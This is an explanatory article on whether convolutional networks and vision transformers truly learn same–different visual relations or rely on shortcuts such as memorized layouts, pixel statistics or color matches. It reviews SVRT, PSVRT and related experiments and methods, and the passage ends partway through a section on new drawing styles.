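# Shortcut features in neural networks trained to judge images as same or different

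## What is a same–different test, and what counts as a shortcut?

In a same–different test, a person, an animal or a computer program judges whether two objects in an image match. The answer depends on the relation between the objects, so a picture of two identical cups and a picture of two identical keys both count as "same", though they have nothing else in common. Honeybees and three-month-old infants can learn the distinction. Ordinary visual questions depend on it too. For example, counting the plates on a table requires recognizing each plate as the same kind of object (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024, *Beyond the Doors of Perception*).

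Artificial neural networks are programs that learn a task by adjusting a large set of internal numbers until their outputs fit labeled examples. For years they did badly at same–different tests. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, noted that this was odd, since networks of the same family had by then surpassed a human observer at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Some later networks do score well, but representing sameness is only one possible explanation for a good score.

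### Problem 1 of the SVRT

Much of this research goes back to the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 sorting problems that Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*. Each problem has two categories of small black-and-white images, separated by a hidden rule. In problem 1, every image contains two closed, irregular curves, which have different shapes in the second category but are exact copies in different places in the first ("same up to translation"). A program draws new curves at random positions for every image, so memorizing particular curves doesn't help.

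Twenty young adults worked through the problems one image at a time, with feedback after each answer. Seven correct answers in a row counted as success, and 35 images without such a run counted as failure. Nineteen of the twenty learned problem 1, after 3.26 examples on average.

Fleuret and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same problem using boosting, a standard method of the time that combines many crude yes-or-no tests on numerical features of the image. With 10,000 training examples and features that only counted black pixels in rectangles, it misclassified 42.7% of new images, compared with 50% for guessing. Features describing edges reduced the error to 12.6%. Adding Fourier and wavelet features, which describe the repeating patterns in an image, reduced it to 1.6%.

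That last number deserves a second look, because nothing in the program picks out two curves and compares them. Fleuret and colleagues put gains of this kind down to symmetries that the Fourier features exposed, and a little arithmetic suggests how. Take a shape whose spectrum is $S(\omega)$ and add an identical copy at displacement $d$. The power spectrum of the whole image is then

$$|S(\omega)|^2\,(2 + 2\cos(\omega \cdot d)),$$

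which falls to zero along evenly spaced stripes, whatever the shape. Two unrelated shapes leave no such regular stripes. A program could therefore sort the images of problem 1 almost perfectly by a statistical trace of exact copying. Whether that amounts to detecting sameness depends on what "same" was supposed to mean.

### "Same" is a choice

Other SVRT problems use looser definitions of "same", and the results vary a good deal with the definition. Fleuret and colleagues trained a separate boosting classifier on each problem. The error rates below are for classifiers trained with the richest feature set on 10,000 examples.

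| SVRT problem | Two shapes are "same" if one matches the other after | People who learned the rule, of 20 | Mean examples needed by those who learned it | Boosting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moving | 19 | 3.26 | 1.6% |
| 19 | moving and resizing | 19 | 4.95 | 38.7% |
| 20 | mirror reflection | 19 | 6.11 | 30.1% |
| 21 | moving, resizing and rotating | 13 | 13.08 | 49.6% |

People needed a few extra examples to handle resizing and reflection. These changes undid most of boosting's success, and adding rotation reduced its accuracy to chance.

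Researchers since then have not settled on one definition. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, count two objects as the same only if they match pixel for pixel, though they acknowledge that one could equally well call two photographs of the same species of parrot "same". *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) takes nearly the opposite position, that sameness should rest on the abstract concept the objects present and not on pixel similarity. Work on human vision has long included sameness up to a transformation. As an example, *Understanding the computational demands underlying visual reasoning* (2021) cites Shepard and Metzler's 1971 experiments, in which people compared pictures of rotated objects. Two images of the same three-dimensional object can have almost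 no pixels in common if the pose or lighting differs.

The definition of "same" has to come first, because it determines what counts as a mistake. A program that lays one object over the other and checks the pixels completely solves problem 1, but it relies on a shortcut if the rule is "same object in any pose". Likewise, a network that accepts a mirror image as "same" may be right or wrong depending on the definition.

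### The networks and their scores

Two types of network appear in most of the experiments. A convolutional network (CNN) applies small learned filters across the whole image in a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. An early filter covers only a small area, so information about two distant objects is first combined in the deeper layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention, which can combine information from any two patches as early as the first layer. Tartaglini and colleagues used ResNet-50, a CNN with 23 million adjustable parameters, and ViT-B/16, a ViT with 86 million. Both are much smaller than the largest systems of 2026.

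Either kind of network can start from random numbers ("from scratch") or from pretraining, which is earlier training on some other task. One common form of pretraining uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with category labels such as "airplane". Another is CLIP, which matches images with their captions and used 400 million images. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image in all later computation. CLIP training adjusts the network until an image's embedding is close to its caption's embedding. After pretraining, experimenters fine-tune the network, which means they continue training it on "same" and "different" images. Pretraining improves performance but makes the results harder to interpret. Lepori and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell true generalization from memory when nobody knows exactly what was in the earlier training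 data.

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly. With equal numbers of "same" and "different" images, guessing yields 50%. But accuracy depends on a cutoff. The network gives each image a "same" score and outputs "same" only if the score is above the cutoff, say 0.5. Suppose that on some new kind of drawing, every "same" image scores 0.9 and every "different" image scores 0.7. The network then always outputs "same", so its accuracy is 50%, even though the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

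The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random "same" image gets a higher "same" score than a random "different" one, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC in the example just given is 1, the maximum. Tartaglini and colleagues used the AUC and found that a misplaced cutoff explained some but not all of their networks' failures on unfamiliar images.

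### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore fit the data: judging by shape, counting white pixels, or judging by location. The network learned to judge by location, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once stars and moons could appear in each other's corners.

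The example depends on the difference between an in-distribution test and a test under distribution shift. An in-distribution test uses new images made by the same process as the training images. It detects memorization, since a network that has only stored its training images will fail on new ones. It cannot detect a shortcut, because the same process puts the same misleading regularity into the test images. Detecting a shortcut requires a distribution shift, which is a change in how the test images are made that leaves the same–different rule intact. The rule must stay intact so that the network's answers can be scored. Geirhos and colleagues note that one could train a network on photographs and test it on white noise, but that shift would leave no right answer.

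Suppose a training set contains 500 "same" images and 500 "different" images, and the two objects in every "different" image differ in color as well as shape. A network learns the rule "if the colors match, output *same*; otherwise output *different*". It classifies all 1,000 training images correctly, as well as 1,000 new images from the same generator. If every object is then painted gray, the correct labels do not change, because the shapes are unchanged. But all the colors now match, so the network outputs "same" every time and is right on 500 images and wrong on 500, an accuracy of 50%. The AUC is also 0.5 because every image gets the same score, so moving the cutoff would not improve the accuracy.

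The regularity need not be perfect. If a fraction $q$ of the "different" pairs happen to share a color, the color rule gets only those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is $1 - q/2$. If a generator picks each object's color at random from 16, one "different" pair in 16 will match in color. The color rule still scores about 97%, which most people would take as evidence that the network had learned to judge same and different.

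Real data sets come close to the invented one. Tartaglini and colleagues built four sets, one of which consists of pairs of shapes that vary in color, texture and outline. The two objects in a "different" pair differ in all three, so a network that compared only color could score 100%.

Sometimes the regularity is unintended. Fleuret and colleagues had equalized the average amount of black in the two categories of each problem, but later found other differences that gave the category away. In the first category of problem 8, a small shape lies inside a larger copy of itself. In the second, the small shape lies outside the large one, or inside it without matching. Black pixels are more spread out when one shape lies outside the other, and a single threshold on that spread sorts the images with 9% error, without testing whether the shapes match or one is inside the other. *Few-Shot Abstract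 Visual Reasoning With Spectral Features* (2019) credits Stabinger and colleagues with a similar finding, that simple pixel-distribution patterns are enough to solve a couple of the SVRT's same–different problems.

The high scores of around 2020 did not settle whether networks learn the same–different rule. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) showed that standard networks can do well on the SVRT's same–different problems, which refuted the stronger claims that such networks could never learn them. According to Nautilus' *Same or Different*, going from six layers to 50 raised accuracy above 90%, but the researchers did not test the deeper network on images from outside the SVRT. The high scores are compatible with the findings of Ricci and colleagues, who had meanwhile built PSVRT, a version of the task with adjustable image variability, and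 concluded that their own networks were learning the arrangements of items instead of the rule.

### What a relational representation would be

The alternative to a shortcut is a relational representation, an internal state that encodes "same" or "different", stays constant across objects, and drives the network's answer. The color-matching network has an internal state that drives its answer, but that state encodes "same color" rather than "same", and the gray images reveal the difference. A network might also contain a state that accurately tracks sameness but does not affect its answer.

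Taken literally, the definition covers every network that answers correctly, because the network's final output is high for "same" and low for "different" whatever the objects are, and that output drives the answer. The claim is only interesting when it concerns an earlier state that the network then uses in its computation. Lepori and colleagues therefore added a harder task, in which each image holds two pairs of objects and the network has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). A network that works this out step by step must first judge each pair and then compare the judgments, so an experimenter can look for those judgments before the last layer.

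Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a network is using a shortcut because, as Lepori and colleagues observe, very different algorithms can produce the same behavior. Geirhos and colleagues draw a rule from this, modeled on a maxim in animal psychology. Researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well. That seems the right default, but it only places the burden of proof on those who claim the ability. To meet it, they need to test the network on changed images or examine its internal workings.

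### Evidence from edited images

A counterfactual image edit changes one property of an image and holds the others fixed. For example, a "different" pair might contain a red square and a blue triangle. If the triangle is repainted red, the shapes still differ, so the correct answer is still "different". If the network's output changes to "same", the output depended on color. As a control, both objects in a red "same" pair can be repainted blue. The answer should stay "same" under both the color rule and the intended rule, so if the output changes, something about the edit itself has disturbed the network. Tartaglini and colleagues extended the idea to every combination of matching and mismatching color, texture and shape.

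This kind of experiment can show that the answer depends on the edited property, at least for the images tested. It does not show how the network computes the answer, and it can only test properties that somebody already suspected. A network that passes the color test may still rely on the layout. Failure can also be ambiguous. Poor accuracy on gray images might mean that the network compared colors, or that gray objects are so unlike its training images that it extracts their shapes badly. The pattern of errors helps distinguish these explanations, because a network that compares colors would answer "same" for every gray pair, whereas one that extracts shapes badly could make errors in both directions.

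### Evidence from probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal states, while the network itself stays fixed. A researcher records those states on many images, trains the probe to predict "same" or "different" from some of the records, and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the internal states contain this information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but they advise care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

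A probe can mislead about what information a network encodes. For example, a powerful probe may memorize its training examples. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on a control task, which uses arbitrary labels that the network would not be expected to encode. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes selectivity as the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both is probably memorizing.

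The other danger is that the probe itself learns a shortcut. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports experiments with internal states that did not contain the concept being probed for. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probe scored about 50%, as it should. As the correlation in the data rose, so did the probe's accuracy, because the probe was using the correlated feature. As in the color example, a probe trained to detect "same" on images in which sameness always coincides with matching color will appear to find sameness in a network that represents only color. Probe data therefore needs the same edits as test data.

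Even a flawless probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, since the probe is separate from the network. A low probe score is also weak evidence that the network lacks a property, because the property may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

### Evidence from interventions

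Researchers test what the network uses by changing an internal state and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The simplest such intervention is ablation, in which they remove or disable part of the network and measure how much performance drops. Belinkov describes a version that targets a single property. Researchers train a linear probe to detect the property, delete the direction in the internal state that the probe relied on, and repeat. The work he reviews found that a network does not always use the properties a probe can detect.

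If accuracy falls after an ablation, the removed part contributed something, but it may not have performed the comparison. For example, destroying a network's ability to detect outlines would also ruin its same–different judgments. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the removed part was unused, since another part may do the same job.

A more specific intervention replaces one value with another. If some direction in the internal state encodes "different", adding it while the network processes a "same" pair should make the network treat the pair as different. Lepori and colleagues did this in a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer, on the task with two pairs, and compared the results with a probe's at each layer. The probe identified each pair's relation almost perfectly from about layer 5 onward, but the intervention worked reliably at layer 5 and then lost its effect. The probe alone would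 not have shown that changing the relation in the same place no longer controlled the answer in the deeper layers.

Interventions need controls, because a large enough push to any internal state may change the output. As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the "same" direction to pairs that were already the same. As expected, this did not flip the answers. They also mention a dispute over distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an internal state to swap. Critics have argued that, when misused, it can find a successful swap that does not correspond to anything the network ordinarily does. A state that drives the answer for colored shapes may also have no such role for line drawings, so researchers have to repeat a successful intervention after a distribution shift.

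## Do networks memorize objects and layouts?

Memorization is the simplest alternative to a relational representation. A network could store the objects it saw in training, or pairs of them, and in effect look up the answer. It could also store layouts, the positions where two objects can appear, and learn a separate comparison for each. An in-distribution test reveals memorized objects but usually not memorized layouts, because the training and test images share the same layouts.

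### Nine networks and 23 problems

*Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) makes the best-known case that CNNs rely on memorization. It shares its main experiments with the shorter conference paper by Ricci and colleagues, which the same three researchers had written. Earlier studies had tried only a few networks, and those networks might have failed because they were poorly designed. The researchers therefore built nine CNNs, with two, four or six convolutional layers and first-layer filters 2, 4 or 6 pixels wide. They trained all nine on each of the 23 SVRT problems, with a million training images and a million test images per problem, and kept the best network's accuracy.

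Even the best networks scored lower on the same–different problems than on problems about spatial relations, such as whether two shapes touch. On problem 20, the mirror-reflection problem that people had learned from about six examples, no network got far above 50%. The networks' scores differed by less than ten points on the spatial problems, but the deeper networks did clearly better on the same–different problems.

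As Kim and colleagues point out, this comparison has a weakness because the SVRT problems differ in their pictures as well as their rules. Problem 2 needs one large shape and one small one, while problem 1 needs two of equal size, so some feature of the pictures, rather than the rule, might make a problem hard. The irregular curves also come from an ad hoc procedure, which makes it difficult to calculate how much a problem's images vary.

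### The same images with two labels

Their second data set, PSVRT (parametric SVRT), removes both problems. Each item is a small square of random black and white pixels, coded as +1 and −1, on a blank background of zeros. Every image has two labels. The same–different label indicates whether the image contains at least two identical items. The spatial label indicates whether the items lie side by side or one above the other, with 45 degrees as the cutoff. A network can train on either label with the same images.

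Kim and colleagues varied the generator's three settings one at a time. For every setting, they trained ten CNNs from random starting values, on 20 million images each. They began with a network with four convolutional layers that could learn both tasks with two 4-pixel items in a 60-pixel image.

| Setting | Range | Held fixed | Effect on same–different learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 30 to 180 pixels | two items of 4 pixels | Lower accuracy, and above 60 pixels more than half of the runs never learned |
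| Item size | 3 to 7 pixels | two items, image size 60 | No visible effect |
| Number of items | 2 to 6 | items of 4 pixels, image size 60 | Lower accuracy |

With the spatial label, every network started learning immediately and soon approached 100% accuracy, whatever the settings. With the same–different label, accuracy stayed at 50% until it suddenly jumped, and in some runs it never did. Among the runs that learned, the average accuracy over all of training fell from about 95% to 80% as images grew larger or more crowded. Wider and deeper networks showed the same trend. They reached higher accuracy when they learned, but more of their runs failed to learn.

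These are training accuracies, which are normally weak evidence about memorization. But the generator made new images throughout training, so the network was always judging images it had not yet trained on. A network that only stored its training images would have stayed near 50%.

The spatial label controls well for the difficulty of the pictures but less well for the difficulty of the question. A network can judge whether two items are side by side from their positions alone, but to judge whether they are the same, it also needs the pixels of both items.

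The design also measures how easily a network learns, which is not quite the same as what it has learned. Kim and colleagues trained new networks for each setting, rather than testing a network that had succeeded in small images on large ones, or training on some layouts and testing on the rest. Their indirect argument is that a network that learns the abstract rule should cope equally well with any variation irrelevant to the rule, and these networks didn't.

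### How a subtraction template works

To explain the pattern, Kim and colleagues proposed as a "working hypothesis" that the networks learn subtraction templates, which are filters with a positive region and a negative region a fixed distance apart. If one item lies in each region, the filter subtracts one from the other. Identical items cancel, and later layers can use the size of the remainder to choose between "same" and "different".

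Two patterns of 2 × 2 pixels are enough to try this out. Reading from left to right and top to bottom, let

$$P = (+1, -1, -1, +1), \qquad Q = (+1, +1, -1, -1).$$

In the simplest template, every weight in the positive region is +1 and every weight in the negative region is −1, so its response to a pair is the sum of the first item's pixels minus the sum of the second's. This means it compares only the total amount of black in each item. It correctly gives $0 - 0 = 0$ for the pair $P, P$, but it also gives $0 - 0 = 0$ for $P, Q$, because both patterns have two black pixels and two white ones.

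Comparing ink would still earn a high score on PSVRT. Two random 4 × 4 patterns contain the same number of black pixels with probability

$$\binom{32}{16} \Big/ 2^{32} \approx 0.14.$$

A network that outputs "same" whenever the ink matches gets those 14% of the "different" pairs wrong and everything else right, for an accuracy of 93%. The best average accuracy over whole training runs in the experiment was slightly higher, about 95%, so ink alone probably doesn't explain how well the best networks did.

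Uneven weights fix the problem. Suppose the weights in the positive region are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and those in the negative region are −1, −2, −4 and −8. The total from the positive region is $1 - 2 - 4 + 8 = 3$ for $P$ and $1 + 2 - 4 - 8 = -9$ for $Q$. The response to $P, P$ is $3 - 3 = 0$, and the response to $P, Q$ is $3 - (-9) = 12$. Each of the 16 possible patterns gives a different total, so among pairs that fill the two regions, only identical ones give zero. Larger items would need very large weights, but a network can get the same result by combining several filters with moderate weights.

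The template fails when the layout changes. If the second copy of $P$ moves one pixel to the right, the negative region covers one blank column and one column of the item. The response is then 9, although the items are still identical. The network needs a separate template for each displacement.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain how a network would distinguish two identical items from blank background. The background consists of zeros, so a template gives a response of zero when it covers no items, just as it does for two identical items. The network would need another signal that both regions contain an item. A first-layer filter in these CNNs is only 4 pixels wide, too narrow to span two separate 4-pixel items, so a template would have to be spread over several layers.

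### Counting the layouts

An item $m$ pixels wide can start at $n - m + 1$ positions along each side of an image $n$ pixels wide. The displacement from one item to the other therefore runs from $-(n - m)$ to $n - m$ in each direction, and the number of possible displacements is

$$(2(n - m) + 1)^2.$$

Two 4-pixel items have $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible displacements at an image size of 60 and $353^2 = 124{,}609$ at an image size of 180. Both totals include 81 displacements at which the items would overlap or touch, and they include each relative position twice, once measured from each item. Removing the overlapping or touching cases and the duplicates leaves about 6,300 and 62,000.

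Tripling the width of the image thus multiplies the number of displacements by about ten. This growth is quadratic, though Ricci and colleagues write that image size increases the number of arrangements "exponentially". In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the growth quadratic for two items and exponential only as the number of items increases. With two items, then, there is no combinatorial explosion in the number of templates, although both versions describe one. But the 20 million training images do have to cover more displacements as the image grows, with an average of about 1,600 images per displacement at size 60 and 160 at size 180.

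A network has more to memorize if it cannot reuse a template across the image. A convolutional filter slides over the whole picture, so one template could serve every pair with the same displacement. But the last layers of these CNNs are fully connected and have separate weights for each location. If the comparison happens there, the network would have to memorize each pair of positions separately. There are $57^4$ (about 11 million) position pairs at size 60 and $177^4$ (about 980 million) at size 180. This number still grows as a power of the image size, but at size 180 the training images cover only a small part of the possibilities.

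Larger images increased both the number of layouts and the average distance between items, so the experiment's learning curves cannot separate the two effects.

### Stored layouts, not stored objects

Ricci and colleagues describe the PSVRT result as convincing evidence that CNNs solve same–different tasks "via rote memorization". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that making the items larger had no visible effect. There are 512 possible patterns of 3 × 3 pixels and about 560 trillion of 7 × 7. Twenty million images with two items each can show at most 40 million patterns, which is fewer than one in ten million of the larger ones. If the networks had been storing items, they should have failed when the items grew.

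The networks therefore compared patterns they had never seen, so if they memorized anything, it was the layouts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction templates do not require memory for specific items, and they write specifically of rote memorization "of all possible spatial arrangements". But a network with a template for every layout would correctly classify every image its generator could make. This strategy counts as a shortcut only because it should fail at displacements that never occurred in training, and PSVRT did not test those.

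The effect of crowding fits the hypothesis less well. Kim and colleagues reasoned that extra items should make the task almost no harder, since one template can find a matching pair in a scene with more than two items. But accuracy fell as the number of items rose, though they call the effect comparatively weak.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested layouts more directly in a small exploratory experiment with ImageNet-pretrained networks and photographs of objects. In one condition the objects could occupy only nine places, which allows 36 pairs of places. In the other they could appear anywhere, which allows roughly 100 million configurations. If a CNN needed a template for each layout, the restriction should have helped a lot. ResNet-50 scored 68.9% on new objects with the restriction and 66.9% without it, and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 89.2% and 88.6%. This suggests that the number of layouts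 is not always what limits a CNN. It does not refute the template hypothesis for small CNNs trained from scratch, because photographs offer color as well as shape and pretraining may have changed how the networks compare objects.

### Has anyone found the templates?

Kim and colleagues inferred subtraction templates from learning curves but offered no evidence from the networks' weights. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) has since described something close to a template in a simpler kind of network, a multilayer perceptron trained on a version of PSVRT. Each unit in the perceptron's first layer has a weight for every pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image.

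The units that counted against "same" had weights in some regions that were the exact opposite of the weights in others, so they computed a difference, as a subtraction template should. The units that counted in favor of "same" had identical weights in all four regions, so they added the items. If $w$ is the shared set of weights, the response to two items $A$ and $B$ is $w \cdot (A + B)$. This tends to be larger in magnitude when $A$ and $B$ are equal, because $w \cdot A$ and $w \cdot B$ often have opposite signs when the items differ. A network with both kinds of unit has a signal for "same" that blank background cannot produce. The perceptron developed similar weights on a second task, with Pentomino shapes.

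So gradual training can produce subtraction templates, along with addition templates that the 2018 hypothesis did not mention. But this network was not convolutional, and the idea that the 2018 CNNs learned templates is still a guess, though it fits most of the learning curves.

*Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) accepts that CNNs might use templates on PSVRT, but treats this as a flaw in the data set rather than an explanation of how CNNs could compare things in general. That seems right about the data set. Matching PSVRT items are upright, pixel-for-pixel copies, and subtraction works only on such copies. If one item were rotated, subtracting it from the other would leave a large remainder even if the two had the same shape.

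### A network that did memorize objects

The journal version adds a test of a different design, called a relation network, on held-out objects. A CNN first describes each location in the image with a list of numbers. The relation network then processes every pair of locations with the same small network and adds up the results. Its designers had reported good results on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about simple colored shapes.

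Sort-of-CLEVR has two shapes and six colors, so there are 12 possible objects. Kim and colleagues made 12 training sets, each with one object left out, and trained the network to judge whether two objects matched in both color and shape. When the left-out object was a cyan square, for example, the training images still contained cyan circles and green squares. Training accuracy passed 80% within 50,000 examples and rose to around 90%. On images that included the left-out object, average accuracy stayed at chance, even after hundreds of thousands of training examples.

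Eleven objects form only 11 "same" pairs and 55 "different" pairs, so a network could memorize the answers to all 66 without comparing the objects. Memorization fits the result well, but average accuracy does not show which kind of errors the network made, because a network that output "different" for every unfamiliar pair and one that guessed at random would both score 50% on a balanced test.

The 4×4-pixel items in PSVRT come in 65,536 patterns, too many for a network to memorize every pair, and the CNNs trained on them handled new patterns easily. The relation network, by contrast, had 11 objects to learn and did not generalize to a twelfth. Networks may memorize objects or layouts when the training set contains few of them, but the two experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

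On PSVRT, the relation network did no better than the CNNs. Its learning deteriorated as the images grew, and none of the ten runs learned at size 180. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the network treating whatever lies at one location as an "object", which may be half an item, two items, or background.

As a control, they then separated the objects by hand, splitting each PSVRT image into two images with one item in each, still in its original position. Two copies of the same CNN each processed one of the images, and a classifier received both outputs. This "Siamese" network learned the same–different task within 5 million images at every setting, and larger images hardly slowed it down.

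The control rules out the explanation that CNNs blur the picture too much to compare small patterns, because the Siamese network used the same convolutional layers. It also supports the idea that CNNs have trouble comparing two items mixed together in one image. But the Siamese network received the items already separated, and separating them is the hardest part of the task. Kim and colleagues present the network as a demonstration of what separating objects achieves, not as a solution. They suggest that brains separate objects through feedback processes such as attention and perceptual grouping, which an ordinary CNN lacks.

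### Memorized squiggles

The clearest sign of memorized training images comes from Tartaglini and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 6,400 images made from 1,200 different "squiggles", closed curves like those in the SVRT. Half of the pairs were "same". The training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, went to zero, but the median accuracy of five runs on new curves from the same generator was 49.8%.

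With 23 million parameters, or about 3,600 per training image, ResNet-50 has enough capacity to memorize the training set. A vision transformer trained from scratch on the same images had similar results, with a training loss near zero and a score of 51.7% on new curves. These results rule out that the networks learned a general comparison, even one limited to squiggles, but leave open whether they stored whole images, pairs of curves, or some accidental feature of each picture.

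Networks could learn from the same 6,400 images without memorizing them. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 84.8% on new squiggles, and one with CLIP pretraining scored 97.7%. Even without pretraining, the same design reached 82.6% on shapes that also differed in color and texture. More varied training data seems to help as well. Tartaglini and colleagues found that an ImageNet-pretrained ViT did well on other kinds of objects, a harder test than new squiggles, only when trained on at least 25,600 images with at least 1,024 different squiggles.

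### Deeper networks pass the test

The CNNs tested in 2018 had at most six to eight convolutional layers, few even for the time. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* repeated the SVRT experiment with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which reached high accuracy on all 23 problems using 28,000 training images per problem, compared with a million in 2018. With only 1,000 images, the same–different problems were again harder than the spatial ones.

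Pretraining could explain much of that result, but it is not essential. In *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks*, Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021) trained a range of CNNs from scratch on four hard SVRT problems, with 400,000 training images for each. The table gives accuracy on 100,000 new images. In problem 5, the network has to detect two pairs of identical shapes. The other three problems involve shapes that are moved (1), reflected (20), or moved, resized and rotated (21).

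| Network | Problem 1 | Problem 5 | Problem 20 | Problem 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, normalized input | 80.1% | 50.0% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| VGG-19 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization, enlarged images | 93.8% | 93.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-18 without skip connections | 98.9% | 99.5% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 97.5% |

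Depth alone does not explain these results, because VGG-19 has one more layer than ResNet-18 and learned nothing. ResNets and DenseNets both have skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, but ResNet-18 did just as well when Messina and colleagues removed them. With batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training, VGG-19 learned two of the four problems. The team admits that the decisive component is hard to identify.

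The problems also varied in difficulty. ResNet-18 needed about 200,000 training images to reach 90% accuracy on problem 1. On problem 21, it had to go through its 400,000 training images more than 17 times, the equivalent of 7 million images.

Small CNNs may also have been capable of more than they showed in 2018. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) returns to the original designs with two, four and six convolutional layers, using ten tasks, each with its own type of shape. It concludes that these networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that a network learns how to learn new ones. If so, the training procedure partly explains the weaker results in 2018.

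### What the high scores refute

The high scores refute the claim that ordinary CNNs cannot learn the SVRT's same–different problems. They also refute the stronger reading of the Siamese control, that a network needs feedback or ready-separated objects to succeed. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* notes that the control showed separating the objects is sufficient, not that it is necessary. The comparison with people was also uneven. Adults take the test after a lifetime of visual experience, so the few examples they need are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for an untrained visual system.

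Memorizing objects cannot explain these networks' success, because they answered correctly about curves they had never seen. Problem 21 requires matching a shape with a rotated and resized copy, which subtracting pixels at a fixed displacement cannot do. Such copies also don't produce the regular stripes that exact copies leave in an image's power spectrum. A ResNet-18 that scores 96.2% on this problem must therefore be using a more flexible method than subtracting pixels or detecting stripes.

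Whether the network uses the relation is a separate question. Messina and colleagues tested their trained networks on the other problems, with mixed results. ResNet-18 trained on problem 21 scored 97.9% on problem 1, whose "same" pairs are a special case of those in problem 21. It also scored 96.0% on the mirror images of problem 20, though problem 21 does not include reflections. The "different" images in its training set showed two unrelated curves, so training never required it to classify mirror images as "same" or "different".

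On problem 5 the same network reached only 54.2%, and none of the ten networks trained on problem 21 got above 63.4%. The curves in problem 5 were of a familiar kind, but each image had four of them. This looks like the dependence on layout that Kim and colleagues suspected. It is not a clean test, though, because networks trained on images with one pair of curves had not been trained to classify images with two pairs. Even so, ResNet-34 trained on problem 1 reached 84.4% on problem 5.

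The deeper networks may therefore still be storing layouts. Neither group repeated the PSVRT experiment with increasingly large images, so it is unclear whether a ResNet would avoid the strain or only show it at larger image sizes. Every shape these networks judged, in training and in testing, was a thin black outline from the SVRT's own generator.

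## What happens when the drawings change but the relation does not?

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, kept the rule of SVRT problem 1 but changed how the shapes are drawn. Two shapes still count as "same" if one is an exact copy of the other in a different place. A network that judges this relation should do about as well on the new drawings as on the old ones.

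### Nine new drawing styles

The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new layer of 1,024 units and a single output on top. Puebla and Bowers trained it on 28,000 images from the original problem 1, updating only the added layers for the first five passes through the images and the whole network for the next ten. They trained ten instances of every network, because identical designs can end up behaving differently, and tested each instance on 5,600 images in the original style and 5,600 in each of nine new styles.

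The researchers measured performance by AUC, so that a badly placed cutoff would not lower the networks' scores. Following a statistics textbook, they called an AUC of 0.9 or more outstanding, 0.8 to 0.9 excellent, 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, and anything lower poor. "Poor" therefore covers everything from chance performance to a weak but real ability to tell the two categories apart.

| Style | The shapes | The two shapes in a "different" pair | ResNet-50 |
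|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Thin outlines of irregular polygons | Unrelated polygons | Excellent or outstanding |
| Regular | Thin outlines of regular polygons | Unrelated polygons | Excellent or outstanding |
| Open | Irregular polygons with one side missing | Unrelated polygons | Excellent or outstanding |
| Wider line | Irregular polygons with outlines two pixels wide | Unrelated polygons | Acceptable |
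| Scrambled | Regular polygons | A polygon and its own displaced pieces | Acceptable |
| Random color | Irregular polygons, with one line color per image | Unrelated polygons | Poor |
| Filled | Irregular polygons filled with black | Unrelated polygons | Poor |
| Lines | A bent line made of two open squares | A bent line and its mirror image | Poor |
| Arrows | A line with one or two triangular heads | An arrow and the same arrow with its heads reversed | Poor |

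On new images in the original style, the AUC was above 0.9. The three new styles with the best results were those that look most like the original curves. The comparison between irregular and random-color polygons is especially useful because the same procedure generates the shapes and only the line color changes. Both shapes in an image have the same color, so color gives no clue to the answer.

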